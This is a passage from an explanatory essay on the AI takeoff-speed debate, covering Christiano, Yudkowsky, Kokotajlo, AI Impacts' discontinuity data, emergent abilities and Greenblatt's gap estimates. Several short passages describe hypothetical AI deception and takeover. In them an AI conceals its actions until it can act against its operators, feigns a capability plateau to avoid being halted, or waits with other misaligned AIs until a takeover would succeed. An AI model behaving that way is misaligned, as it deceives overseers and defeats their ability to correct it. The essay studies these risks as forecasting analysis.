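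Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also rejected Bostrom's milestones. He preferred to ask whether a system could match an average human engineer in at least one messy, real-world scientific field, and whether it was strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competitor. He thought MIRI and Christiano disagreed less about whether takeoff would take months or years than about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's, would follow an earlier system that was nearly as good in every way that mattered strategically.

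This persuaded Arnold that he had named the wrong thing. He now thought that smooth versus sharp was a real but unimportant point of disagreement.

### The case against output

Many people adopted Christiano's test over the next two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued against it in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Output and the point of no return both depend on AI capabilities, but they may depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who uses output to judge the danger therefore has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

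He gave several reasons why the point of no return might come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Accelerating the world economy also requires designing products, testing them and building factories, which could take longer than a political or military takeover. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI research to themselves, so that output stayed flat while capability rose.

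Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse it. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He admitted that the analogy was far from perfect. One commenter came to think that the Industrial Revolution supported part of the argument less than they had supposed.

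Kokotajlo's two invented scenarios are more useful for defining takeoff. In one, new AI takes years to spread through the economy. Weaker systems are already very profitable, everyone is alarmed about AI, and many projects are competing. Then research suddenly accelerates, and growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent as several years of inventions reach the economy together. Kokotajlo would call this takeoff slow because people had plenty of warning, but it would be fast by Christiano's test.

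In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and scales up an existing design into a human-level AI. The AI costs \$10,000 per hour of thought, so it hardly affects the economy at first, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opponents. People lose control before growth rises, and growth then rises gradually enough to pass Christiano's test.

Kokotajlo proposed to define a slower takeoff by five conditions that hold before the point of no return: smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm, progress spread across many projects, and a world that is already strange. These conditions are closer to what people want to know when they ask about takeoff, but they are vague, as he acknowledged, and a takeoff could meet only some of them. Economists could use published figures to determine whether a takeoff met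 Christiano's test, but only after the fact.

Even those figures can miss large improvements in AI. Another critic of the test pointed out that statisticians measure output against a basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of the basket, by value, ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The basket then costs 55 percent of what it did, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If the affected half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the same money buys about twice as much, so a further thousandfold improvement in what AI can do would raise this measure by only about 10 percent.

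### Yudkowsky's reply

MIRI published no full reply to Christiano's essay for three years. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a forum question from that period, Bensinger explained that the silence didn't mean his colleagues agreed with Christiano or thought the matter unimportant. They had other work to do, and their views had many parts to explain. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains his comments and the conversation that followed.

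Christiano's description of a fast takeoff did not match what Yudkowsky expected, which was growth of about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died, with no period of 3,000 percent growth in between. If the first one-year doubling could include an AI consuming the solar system over a few days, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He therefore expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, but one that would never appear in economic data.

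Yudkowsky accepted that powerful systems have precursors, but he considered it invalid to infer from a precursor's existence that it had a large impact. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but the earlier experimental piles hadn't produced much useful power. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't working aeroplanes that were merely 80 percent slower. AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to start replacing other methods. AlphaGo used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in Go-playing ability. An earlier system might therefore share 95 percent of a later system's technology and have almost none of its impact.

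A small improvement can also change what it makes sense for an AI to do. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators. If it can conceal only 95 percent of what it is doing, it should wait, since the operators would notice the rest. Once it can conceal everything, it can act. Its behaviour changes suddenly, even though its ability to conceal may have improved smoothly.

He thought output was especially unlikely to give a warning, because regulation and inertia keep it on trend. If an AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, people don't get the vaccine much sooner, because most of the delay is in approval and distribution. This is an objection to measuring takeoff by output, and someone who accepts it can still expect capability to rise smoothly. His examples of precursors, however, are meant to show that capability itself can jump. Scott Alexander combined the two points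 in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writing that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which metric to plot, but not as it happens.

Yudkowsky also argued again from the comparison with chimpanzees. A fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans a huge range of new abilities, so he concluded that some small changes in the design of a mind must have very large effects. Developers might find such a change before weaker AI had spread through the economy. He granted that current AI training methods might follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, but he thought Christiano was treating one particular relationship between technology and impact as the default.

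### Crowded fields

Christiano's main defence was that large leaps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work. He considered this an extremely strong regularity for big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. He argued that Go-playing programs could leap ahead because hardly anyone had been investing in them. AI that could take over the world would leap ahead in the same way only if people were neglecting the abilities that make a takeover possible. Yudkowsky thought that progress could come in bursts even in chess, with a jump for Deep Blue, a slower period and another jump for DeepMind's systems.

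One commenter objected that whether a field is "crowded" depends on where one draws its boundary. Fairly few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers started, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small group built transformative AI with a new technique, someone could always say afterwards that the technique had been an uncrowded field.

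Christiano answered that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a large field, people notice the new technology and invest heavily in it well before it catches up, so one can follow continuous curves for the old and new technologies and estimate when they will cross. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. The commenter replied that this might make progress predictable over the next year, but not over the next decade, since nobody can plot the progress of a technique that hasn't been invented yet. I think the commenter is right. A few years of warning might be enough to pass Christiano's test, but they wouldn't make the whole path to transformative AI predictable.

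Christiano and his critics were less certain than the debate makes them sound. Christiano put about 30 percent on a fast takeoff by his own test, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent on the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky described. Kokotajlo put 70 percent on a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense but about 85 percent by Christiano's test, a 15-point difference that came only from the definition.

Christiano said he had set the threshold to be faster than any plausible historical precedent. Someone pointed out that AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, had searched estimates of past output for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling four times as long, and had found two. Both fell between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, roughly when people were taking up farming. The output figures for that period are mostly guesses about population combined with an assumption that output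 per person hardly changed. Christiano agreed he had been wrong about the precedents, though he suspected that better data would make those accelerations look more gradual.

Kokotajlo also noticed that the test ties takeoff to timelines. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would mean roughly that the economy doubled in 2029 and had already doubled once between 2025 and 2028. Growth should then have been speeding up by 2021, but it wasn't, and nothing like a four-year doubling has happened since. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano accepted that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. Christiano took the lack of acceleration mainly as a reason to doubt that AGI would come so soon, while Kokotajlo mainly doubted that takeoff would be slow.

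### Smooth, abrupt and chunky worlds

Arnold returned to the subject in the comments on the 2021 exchange. He thought some people used Christiano's view as an excuse to believe in a rosier future, but he found the future Christiano described potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's. He argued that in a smooth takeoff, nobody can plan one decisive action and assume the world will look much the same by the time they carry it out. He also thought ordinary machine-learning systems might run out of control and kill everyone before any AI had begun to improve itself in earnest.

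He now distinguished several possible worlds. In an abrupt one, life goes on much as it does today until suddenly somebody has a decisive advantage or everyone is dead. In a chunky one, progress comes in a few leaps on the way to an intelligence explosion. He divided the smooth world in two, according to whether smoothness is measured by output or by something like the number of AI breakthroughs per year. He admitted that breakthroughs would be hard to count, but he cared more about them because AI that speeds up AI research seemed strategically important regardless of output.

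Arnold noted that Yudkowsky's point about bureaucracy applied only to a smooth takeoff measured by output. A company such as DeepMind could use its own advances to do more AI research without asking a regulator or selling anything. It might eventually build its own bureaucracy, but its best researchers could also just talk to each other and get on with the work.

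## 2018 to 2023: smoothness as agreement with past trends

Arnold's sharp takeoff involves a change in the shape of the curve, but he didn't say how big the change has to be, and any real record of progress is a bit jagged. In 2018, Katja Grace of AI Impacts proposed a rule that works for any technology. She called an advance a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above where the past trend would have put it, and she measured its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates this with a chart of chess programs that includes a 2007 advance worth a bit over five years.

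Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old pace, a gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five years have passed, so the invention came 95 years early:

$$\frac{800 - 600}{2} - 5 = 95$$

This example comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that the group last revised substantially in 2020.

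The size of a discontinuity depends on both the leap and the earlier pace of progress. If the measure had already been rising by 40 units a year, a rise of the same 200 units over five years would match the trend, and there would be no discontinuity. In a fast-moving field, an advance therefore has to be very large to count. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post about how often technologies jump, imagined a secret government AI project costing a trillion dollars when the largest projects cost about 100 million. At the rate training computation was then growing, this ten-thousandfold leap would equal slightly under four years of progress, short of the ten years AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

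Grace also excluded cases where something was made or done for the first time. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number in the world went from zero to one, which her formula counts as infinitely many years of progress, but that jump is uninteresting. AI Impacts argued that an entirely new AI ability, perhaps the most important kind of first, would still show up in the trends if it were important enough to transform the economy, because it would also move some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit.

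### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. Some came from a bounty and from questions on social media, others from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then looked for measures with usable data, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

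They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred. Many of these were in trends too irregular to support a reliable forecast. A researcher judged only 20 to be clear departures from an established trend, and 14 of those were of at least a hundred years. Ten events produced all 14. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the telegraph cable of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic.

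Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of ten years. Chess ratings had none between 1984 and 2018, and image recognition had none when AlexNet, a neural network, won the field's main contest in 2012. However, the researchers had only two years of earlier contest data to compare AlexNet with.

About 32 percent of the trends contained at least one clear jump of a century or more. The researchers went looking for technologies that had jumped, so this figure should not be read as the chance that AI will jump. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Twelve seemed to have had a big one. If a third of those survived closer inspection, the rate would be 4 in 50,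 or 8 percent. These judgments rest mostly on encyclopedia entries, and the post then raises the figure to about 30 percent for AI without claiming a principled method.

A researcher from AI Impacts pointed out in the comments that the rate also depends on whether AI is more like a single device or a broad field such as robotics. A broad field has many places where a jump could happen, but most of them may not matter much. A jump in diagnosing cancer would be less worrying than a jump in predicting geopolitics.

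The history does give a reason to ask for arguments that AI is special, and AI Impacts found the ones it examined weak. One argument was that whoever builds a human-level AI can quickly run huge numbers of copies. But people can copy any software. A new audio player causes no jump when it spreads to millions of computers, because on each one it replaces a slightly worse player. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could start one.

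AI Impacts wrote that the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last. But it added that if growth became fast enough soon enough, it would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". Someone could therefore accept everything AI Impacts found about jumps and still expect superintelligence a few months after human-level AI.

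The method is also poor at detecting a change of pace, which Arnold would have called sharp. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of ten years when it compared each record with straight-line progress across all the earlier ones. After two surprising advances in a row, the researchers also treated the new pace as the trend. If AI research became ten times faster and stayed that way, at most the first couple of advances would register as jumps.

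### Barnett's turn from clock time to surprise

Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) inverts Grace's definition. It defines continuous takeoff as progress roughly in line with the past, with no single project jumping far ahead of everything before it. Its example of continuous but fast progress is the generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. In 2014 these networks made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper improved a little on the last and used more computation.

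Barnett cared about lunges because they determine how people can make AI safe. If each system is only slightly better than its predecessors, including the ones people use to monitor it, then people can notice a system pursuing the wrong aims, shut it down and fix the next one. He thought a failure in such a world would look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista, than a takeover. If one system suddenly became far more capable than everything around it, its makers would have to get its values right the first time. He gave clock time little weight because this argument depends on the size of the step from one system to the next.

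His definition combines two conditions, either of which can hold without the other. A published discovery could lift every project far above the trend on the same day, giving none of them a lead. A single country could also pull far ahead without any jump. Barnett accepted this second possibility and gave the example of rifles, which became only a little more accurate each decade but still gave countries that could manufacture them a large advantage over countries that couldn't.

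One commenter described how a takeoff could be continuous in Barnett's sense and still end abruptly. In this scenario, people can build superhuman AIs that are misaligned but individually too weak to take over. The AIs mostly follow instructions, so each company profits from deploying more of them while adding only slightly to the danger. At some hard-to-predict point, the AIs are together powerful enough to take over, and a cascade of failures leaves them in control. Barnett expected people to learn from failed attempts before any succeeded. That seems less comforting if the AIs can tell when an attempt would fail and choose to wait.

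The commenters also tried the definition on AlphaGo. Barnett's impression was that it had been a real discontinuity, and he explained it much as Christiano did, by how little others had spent on Go. Another reader quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who wasn't sure that AlphaGo had broken the trend. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Progress then slowed for a while, so extending the trend shortly before AlphaGo would probably have given a later date and made the program look more surprising.

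By the time of his 2020 survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett was treating this as one definition among many. Rohin Shah, who summarized the survey for a newsletter on alignment research, thought the definitions varied along three main axes:

- **Locality:** whether one project outpaces the rest of the world or many advance together.
- **Clock time:** how long takeoff lasts, as in Bostrom's definition.
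- **The trend in world output:** whether growth stays exponential, speeds up gradually or breaks.

On the last axis, Shah's reading conflicts with Barnett's wording. Under Shah's summary, there is no takeoff if output keeps growing exponentially at its old rate, even if somebody eventually builds superintelligence. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one that stays on the trend. The two are compatible only if Barnett's trend is in AI capability rather than output, or if the past trend was already accelerating.

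Another commenter on the survey added the shape of the curve and whether leading projects become harder to catch as they grow. The survey also includes the "event horizon", a point after which existing models of the future no longer work. Barnett considered this essentially the opposite of a continuous takeoff, which makes sense if continuity is about what people can predict.

### Steep curves, old trends and coarse clocks

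Barnett never meant "continuous" in the mathematical sense, in which a change can be continuous without being gradual, but *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) defends something close to that sense. It compares a true step with a cliff that only looks like a step from a distance, and argues that the difference matters because a steep but continuous rise includes systems of intermediate capability. If AIs that are bad at deceiving people come before AIs that are good at it, developers can catch the less capable deceivers, learn from them and halt training when the curve starts to steepen.

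A commenter asked whether a true step differs in practice from a system that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The reply was that developers could still stop the training run if they had a fast enough automatic check. The commenter then supposed that someone invents a new learning algorithm tomorrow and runs it for two days, and that the system reaches preschool level after the first. The developers could still stop the run in principle, but they would have to be watching, and another reader noted that the AI might pretend to have stalled at human level.

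How often people check capability matters a lot. If capability on some scale rises a thousandfold in 24 hours at a steady exponential rate, it grows by about a third between hourly checks and about 32-fold between checks 12 hours apart. With monthly checks, the whole rise happens between two checks. Intermediate systems are useful only to people who can examine them in time, so the defence of continuity depends on clock time too.

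Barnett raised a more serious problem in his own survey, which is that the answer depends on the choice of trend. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. A forecast that extended the eighteenth century's progress would have been far too low, so by that standard the Industrial Revolution was a break. But if one fits a hyperbola, the accelerating curve described earlier, to ten thousand years of world output, the revolution looks like a continuation.

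The ship data in AI Impacts' study show how much can depend on this choice. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships had eleven discontinuities of at least ten years relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic one. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

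Those small numbers are partly a product of the curve. If the trend is

$$C(t) = \frac{k}{T - t}$$

then it reaches any level $L$ at time $T - k/L$, which is always before $T$. An advance at time $t$ can therefore never be more than $T - t$ years early, however large it is. The ship curve went to infinity in the late 1860s, so even a ship the size of a continent would have been only about a decade early in 1858. Similarly, someone who expects infinite capability in 2030 cannot be surprised by more than four years in 2026. As a test of smoothness, this is close to useless when it matters most.

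In such cases, AI Impacts researchers expected linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly showed something else, and they didn't search for curves that fit better. This convention is somewhat arbitrary, and it can make an orderly acceleration count as a series of jumps, but it stops people from choosing a curve after an event to make the event look normal. Barnett's definition would be safer with a similar rule, because "what we would have expected" means little unless somebody wrote the expectation down beforehand.

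**The choice of time scale.** The Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a chart covering ten thousand years, but a manufacturer reading annual figures in 1820 could follow the changes as they happened. The interval between measurements can even create a discontinuity in Grace's sense. If a capability follows $10/(10-t)$, with $t$ in years, someone who measures it in years 0, 5 and 9 gets 1, 2 and 10. Capability doubled in the first five years, so at that exponential rate the next fivefold rise would take 11.6 years. It took four, which is a discontinuity of 7.6 years. Someone who measures every year through year 9, and expects each year to repeat the previous year's growth rate, never finds progress more than about nine months ahead of expectation.

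A critic of *A prior for technological discontinuities* thought this made the idea nearly worthless, because a researcher with enough archives and hindsight can find some variable that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval, including the coronavirus pandemic. The critic preferred to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved gradually, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs. The post's reply was that radar counted as a big discontinuity, even though engineers had gone through several versions during the war, because progress was so fast that German submarines quickly became much less effective. That judgment is sensible, but it already depends on how long the Germans had to react.

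### Jumps that depend on the measure

Even with the trend and the time scale fixed, the same event can be a jump by one measure and ordinary progress by another. AI Impacts' case studies contain several examples.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Cost-effectiveness of explosives | No clear progress |
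| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Tallest structure ever built | About 10,000 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Tallest freestanding structure then standing | 54 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Flight airspeed | Under 10 |

The flight is the most useful comparison for AI. Between 1903 and 1976, airspeed only once jumped by ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, in 1956. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since the Wright brothers, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. The record then jumped, because it reflected years of improvement in speed all at once. Similarly, if an AI needs to be reliable enough to finish a long research project without help, steady improvements in reliability could lead to a sudden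 jump in research progress.

In language models, this question became a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so they could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, scores stayed close to zero up to a certain model size and then rose rapidly.

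Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring was often responsible. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability $p$. It then passes an all-or-nothing test with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten points, the score goes from 0.1 to 0.6, 2.8, 10.7, 34.9 and 100 percent. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the apparent leaps in arithmetic by GPT-3 models mostly became gradual improvements.

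The smoother measure helps forecasters more than users. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one serious bug may not run. If the all-or-nothing score determines whether a model is useful, its usefulness does rise suddenly, and the smoother measure mainly helps people anticipate the rise.

Scoring doesn't explain every case either. Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, models stayed near chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. Zhao and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). When they repeatedly trained small models from different random starting points, some learned a task while others of the same size failed. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with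 model size. Someone who trained one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on luck. Large AI companies can rarely afford to repeat their biggest training runs, so they may see only the breakthrough.

People had a similar argument about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest earlier model, only a few months old, had 17 billion. In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one reader considered GPT-3 an almost perfect example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had followed a known relationship between a model's size and its skill at predicting text. Another agreed that it probably wasn't a jump in anything strategically important, but argued that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still improve suddenly at reasoning or writing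 code.

Whether progress looks smooth can also depend on the horizontal axis. *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero look much less like jumps when their skill is plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the date. But governments and safety researchers work in calendar time, so they still face a jump even if it disappears when plotted against effort.

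### Speed in time, smoothness in capability

By 2023 some people had stopped using one word for both the speed and the smoothness of takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, published that year, reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy as charitably as possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written only of "slow" takeoff. Like CeSIA's textbook chapter, the essay treats speed and smoothness as separate, with speed measured in time and smoothness in capability, and allows every combination.

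The essay gives separate reasons to want a slow takeoff and a continuous one. A slow takeoff would give governments and everyone else the time they need to respond, an argument much like Bostrom's. A continuous takeoff would help researchers use one generation of AI to align the next, such as GPT-5 to align GPT-6, because the new system wouldn't be too far beyond the old one. According to the essay, continuity is valuable for this purpose even if takeoff is relatively fast.

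If computing power accumulates while nobody is allowed to train large models, takeoff could be both faster and less continuous, because a developer who later gets permission could use all that power at once. The essay calls this unused capacity a "compute overhang" and presents it as a reason to keep progress steady now, even if that means reaching powerful AI sooner. A commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology.

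The company in the opening example would have a fast and continuous takeoff, and its researchers might at least be able to use each model to check the next. In a thirty-year takeoff with two enormous leaps, legislatures would have plenty of time to respond, but at each leap researchers would have to judge a new system with help only from far weaker models.

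## 2024: the dispute over curve shape and gap length

Six years after Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp", people were still using "slow takeoff" to describe the future Christiano expected. In September 2024, Arnold asked them to stop in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He had assumed for years that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. The mistake was easy to make because Christiano, who popularized the phrase, happened to expect both smooth progress and long timelines.

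### Why a "slow" takeoff might come sooner

Arnold's main complaint was that a smooth takeoff might well reach superintelligence earlier than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so the help accumulates for years, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end.

Suppose superintelligence is 20 years of research away at today's pace. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes nothing until people have done 19 years of that research, and then it finishes the rest in a week. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps from the start, and the pace of research rises by 15 percent a year, so the 20 years of work take about nine and a half. If the smooth takeoff starts when research is going twice as fast as today, it lasts about four and a half years and ends more than nine years before the sharp takeoff begins.

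This calculation assumes that both futures need the same amount of research, which many people who expect a sharp takeoff would deny. If a small change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects, as Yudkowsky thought, somebody might find that change in any year, including next year. One commenter also pointed out that a smooth takeoff could take longer if small improvements didn't compound until late. Arnold only "weakly" expected smooth takeoffs to come sooner on average, which seems about right.

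Some readers defended the old terms. One said that "fast" described how steep the curve was, and that flying from Los Angeles to New York on Friday is still faster than driving there on Monday, even though the driver may arrive first. Arnold answered that if a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, it would be confusing to say that the fastest flight gets in at five and the slowest at two. The reader decided the terms were bad, since people discussing AI usually want to know how soon it will arrive. But he still suspected that people were confused about the underlying ideas, and that new words wouldn't help much with that.

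Arnold worried most about policymakers who were only starting to follow AI and might take "slow takeoff" to mean they had plenty of time. He offered to bet that this misunderstanding would have real consequences. Someone was willing to bet that no president would use the phrase in a speech, but Arnold had a less visible failure in mind, such as an adviser briefing the president from a report by someone who had misunderstood the phrase.

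Another commenter remembered people recommending Christiano's "slow" takeoff as the sensible alternative to Yudkowsky's foom, apparently without noticing that Christiano had compared it to the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, that would be 18 months. Someone else thought Christiano had historically expected more like five to ten years, but even so, few people would guess from the word "slow" that 18 months was under discussion.

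Arnold suggested two pairs of replacements, "smooth" and "sharp" or "soft" and "hard", neither of which suggests a date. He leaned slightly towards "soft" and "hard", because they had a longer history and people might be less likely to mishear them as "short". He was also fine with "continuous" and "discontinuous", but didn't expect people to keep using such long words. He held a poll in the comments, where somebody proposed "exponential" and "explosive" because "smooth" might sound like good news.

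### The reply about duration

One commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought "smooth" and "sharp" didn't naturally refer to the most important quantity, which he considered to be the time from the first AI that could be transformatively useful to the first AI that was qualitatively far above humans in general. He wrote that takeoff could be smooth because developers were simply scaling up their models with more computation, yet this time could still be short or even zero.

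He also cared about a narrower gap, between AI that could triple the labour going into research and AI that could make the best human scientists obsolete without being much smarter than them. He defined these milestones by what AI could do, whereas Christiano's test uses world output, which also depends on how AI affects the world.

Greenblatt's expectations show why he wanted to separate those questions. If AI came soon and improved mainly through better software, and nobody deliberately slowed it down, he tentatively expected it to far surpass humans before world output was growing by 25 percent a year. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, so such a takeoff would probably be fast by Christiano's test, even if capability had risen smoothly.

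He was tempted to call takeoffs "long duration" and "short duration" but admitted this was clumsy. Arnold preferred "long" and "short" if people were going to name takeoffs this way, but someone else thought those words were too close to "long timelines" and "short timelines". Arnold agreed that the real problem might be the similarity between "takeoff" and "timelines".

### Arnold's six worlds

Arnold wasn't convinced at first that the distinction mattered. He answered by describing six ways AI progress could go, but he didn't classify them by the length of the gap. Most of his descriptions don't specify it.

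| World | Shape | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling leads all the way to superintelligence, without self-improvement | Smooth | Open |
| Scaling, better algorithms and self-improvement all contribute | Smooth | Open |
| Scaling looks smooth until self-improvement dramatically changes the curve | Smooth, then sharp | Open, but short if the change comes early |
| Self-improvement takes over from scaling without going very quickly, perhaps after a plateau | Smooth, unless the plateau is pronounced | Open, probably long |
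| Progress was never smooth, and self-improvement suddenly takes off | Sharp | Days or months |
| Progress was never smooth, and self-improvement starts growth like today's | Sharp at first, then smooth | Open, probably long |

The third world is the hardest to classify. It looks the same, until self-improvement changes the curve, as a world in which scaling continues all the way. Someone who fits a trend to past models will therefore forecast a smooth takeoff in both worlds, and the forecast will be badly wrong for the third.

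The length of the gap depends on when the curve bends. Suppose ability on some scale doubles every year, and superintelligence is ten doublings above the first transformative AI. Without a bend, the gap is ten years. If ability starts doubling every month as soon as transformative AI arrives, the gap is ten months. If the same change comes five doublings later, the gap is five years and five months. This last takeoff is sharp but fairly long, and at the bend, people relying on the old trend would think they had five years left when they had five months.

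It is easy to see how self-improvement could bend the curve. Suppose AI does some share $f$ of the work of AI research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast as before. If AI's share rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent in steps of ten points, research goes 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 times as fast. The share of automated work rises in a straight line, but most of the acceleration comes in the last two steps.

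Christiano would presumably point out that people would see research going 2.5 and 3.3 times as fast before it went ten times as fast. If each step took two years, this might look like Arnold's second world, in which scaling and self-improvement combine smoothly, but with two-week steps it would look like the third. Arnold didn't say how sudden the change had to be, so the boundary between these worlds depends on clock time even though he meant to describe the shape of the curve.

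After listing the six worlds, Arnold wrote that the smooth-looking ones still felt to him like smooth takeoffs. He thought the time from transformative AI to superintelligence might be a key variable after all, but suggested that people could already express it by saying "smooth takeoff, long timelines". He added that he had become less confident while thinking about it.

His suggestion is understandable, because if progress is so slow that transformative AI is decades away, one might expect the last stretch to be slow too.

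### A short takeoff in the distant future

Greenblatt's counterexample was a world where scaling works all the way to superintelligence but takes a huge amount of computation. Transformative AI takes $3 \times 10^{33}$ computing operations to train, and superintelligence takes $10^{34}$, only about 3.3 times as many. If the computation used for the largest training run grows by a factor of $g$ every year, the gap in years is

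$$\frac{\log(10/3)}{\log g}$$

If $g$ is about 3.3, the gap is a year, as in Greenblatt's version.

How far away this takeoff would be also depends on how much computation developers use today. In *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt said that GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. If we round that down to $3 \times 10^{26}$, transformative AI in the example would need ten million times as much computation as Mythos.

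| Yearly growth in computation | Wait for transformative AI | Gap to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 10 years | 9 months |
| 3.3-fold | 13 years | 12 months |
| Twofold | 23 years | 21 months |

If computation only doubles each year, transformative AI is 23 years away, and superintelligence arrives less than two years after it. Timelines in this scenario are long only in the sense that the wait for transformative AI is long, since it is far from today's systems. The gap that follows is still short because superintelligence is close to transformative AI.

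The curve can also be smooth. Suppose a model's score on some test rises by ten points whenever its developers use ten times as much computation. With 3.3-fold annual growth, the score rises by about 5.2 points a year during the 13-year wait and by another 5.2 points during the takeoff. Nothing on the chart marks the start or end of the takeoff. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that steady improvement on a benchmark doesn't show which point on the graph is transformative.

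Whether a takeoff counts as distant also depends on when someone makes the forecast. Greenblatt thought a smooth and short takeoff before 2029 was "pretty likely". Someone who made the same prediction in 2000 would have been predicting long timelines.

The short gap in the example depends on the numbers Greenblatt chose, so it doesn't show that the actual gap will be short. If superintelligence needed a thousand times as much computation as transformative AI, the gap would be more than four years even if computation grew fivefold each year. He said the gap might be short because the two systems might need similar amounts of computation, or because computation might still be growing quickly if the largest training runs were still affordable, perhaps costing less than \$100 billion.

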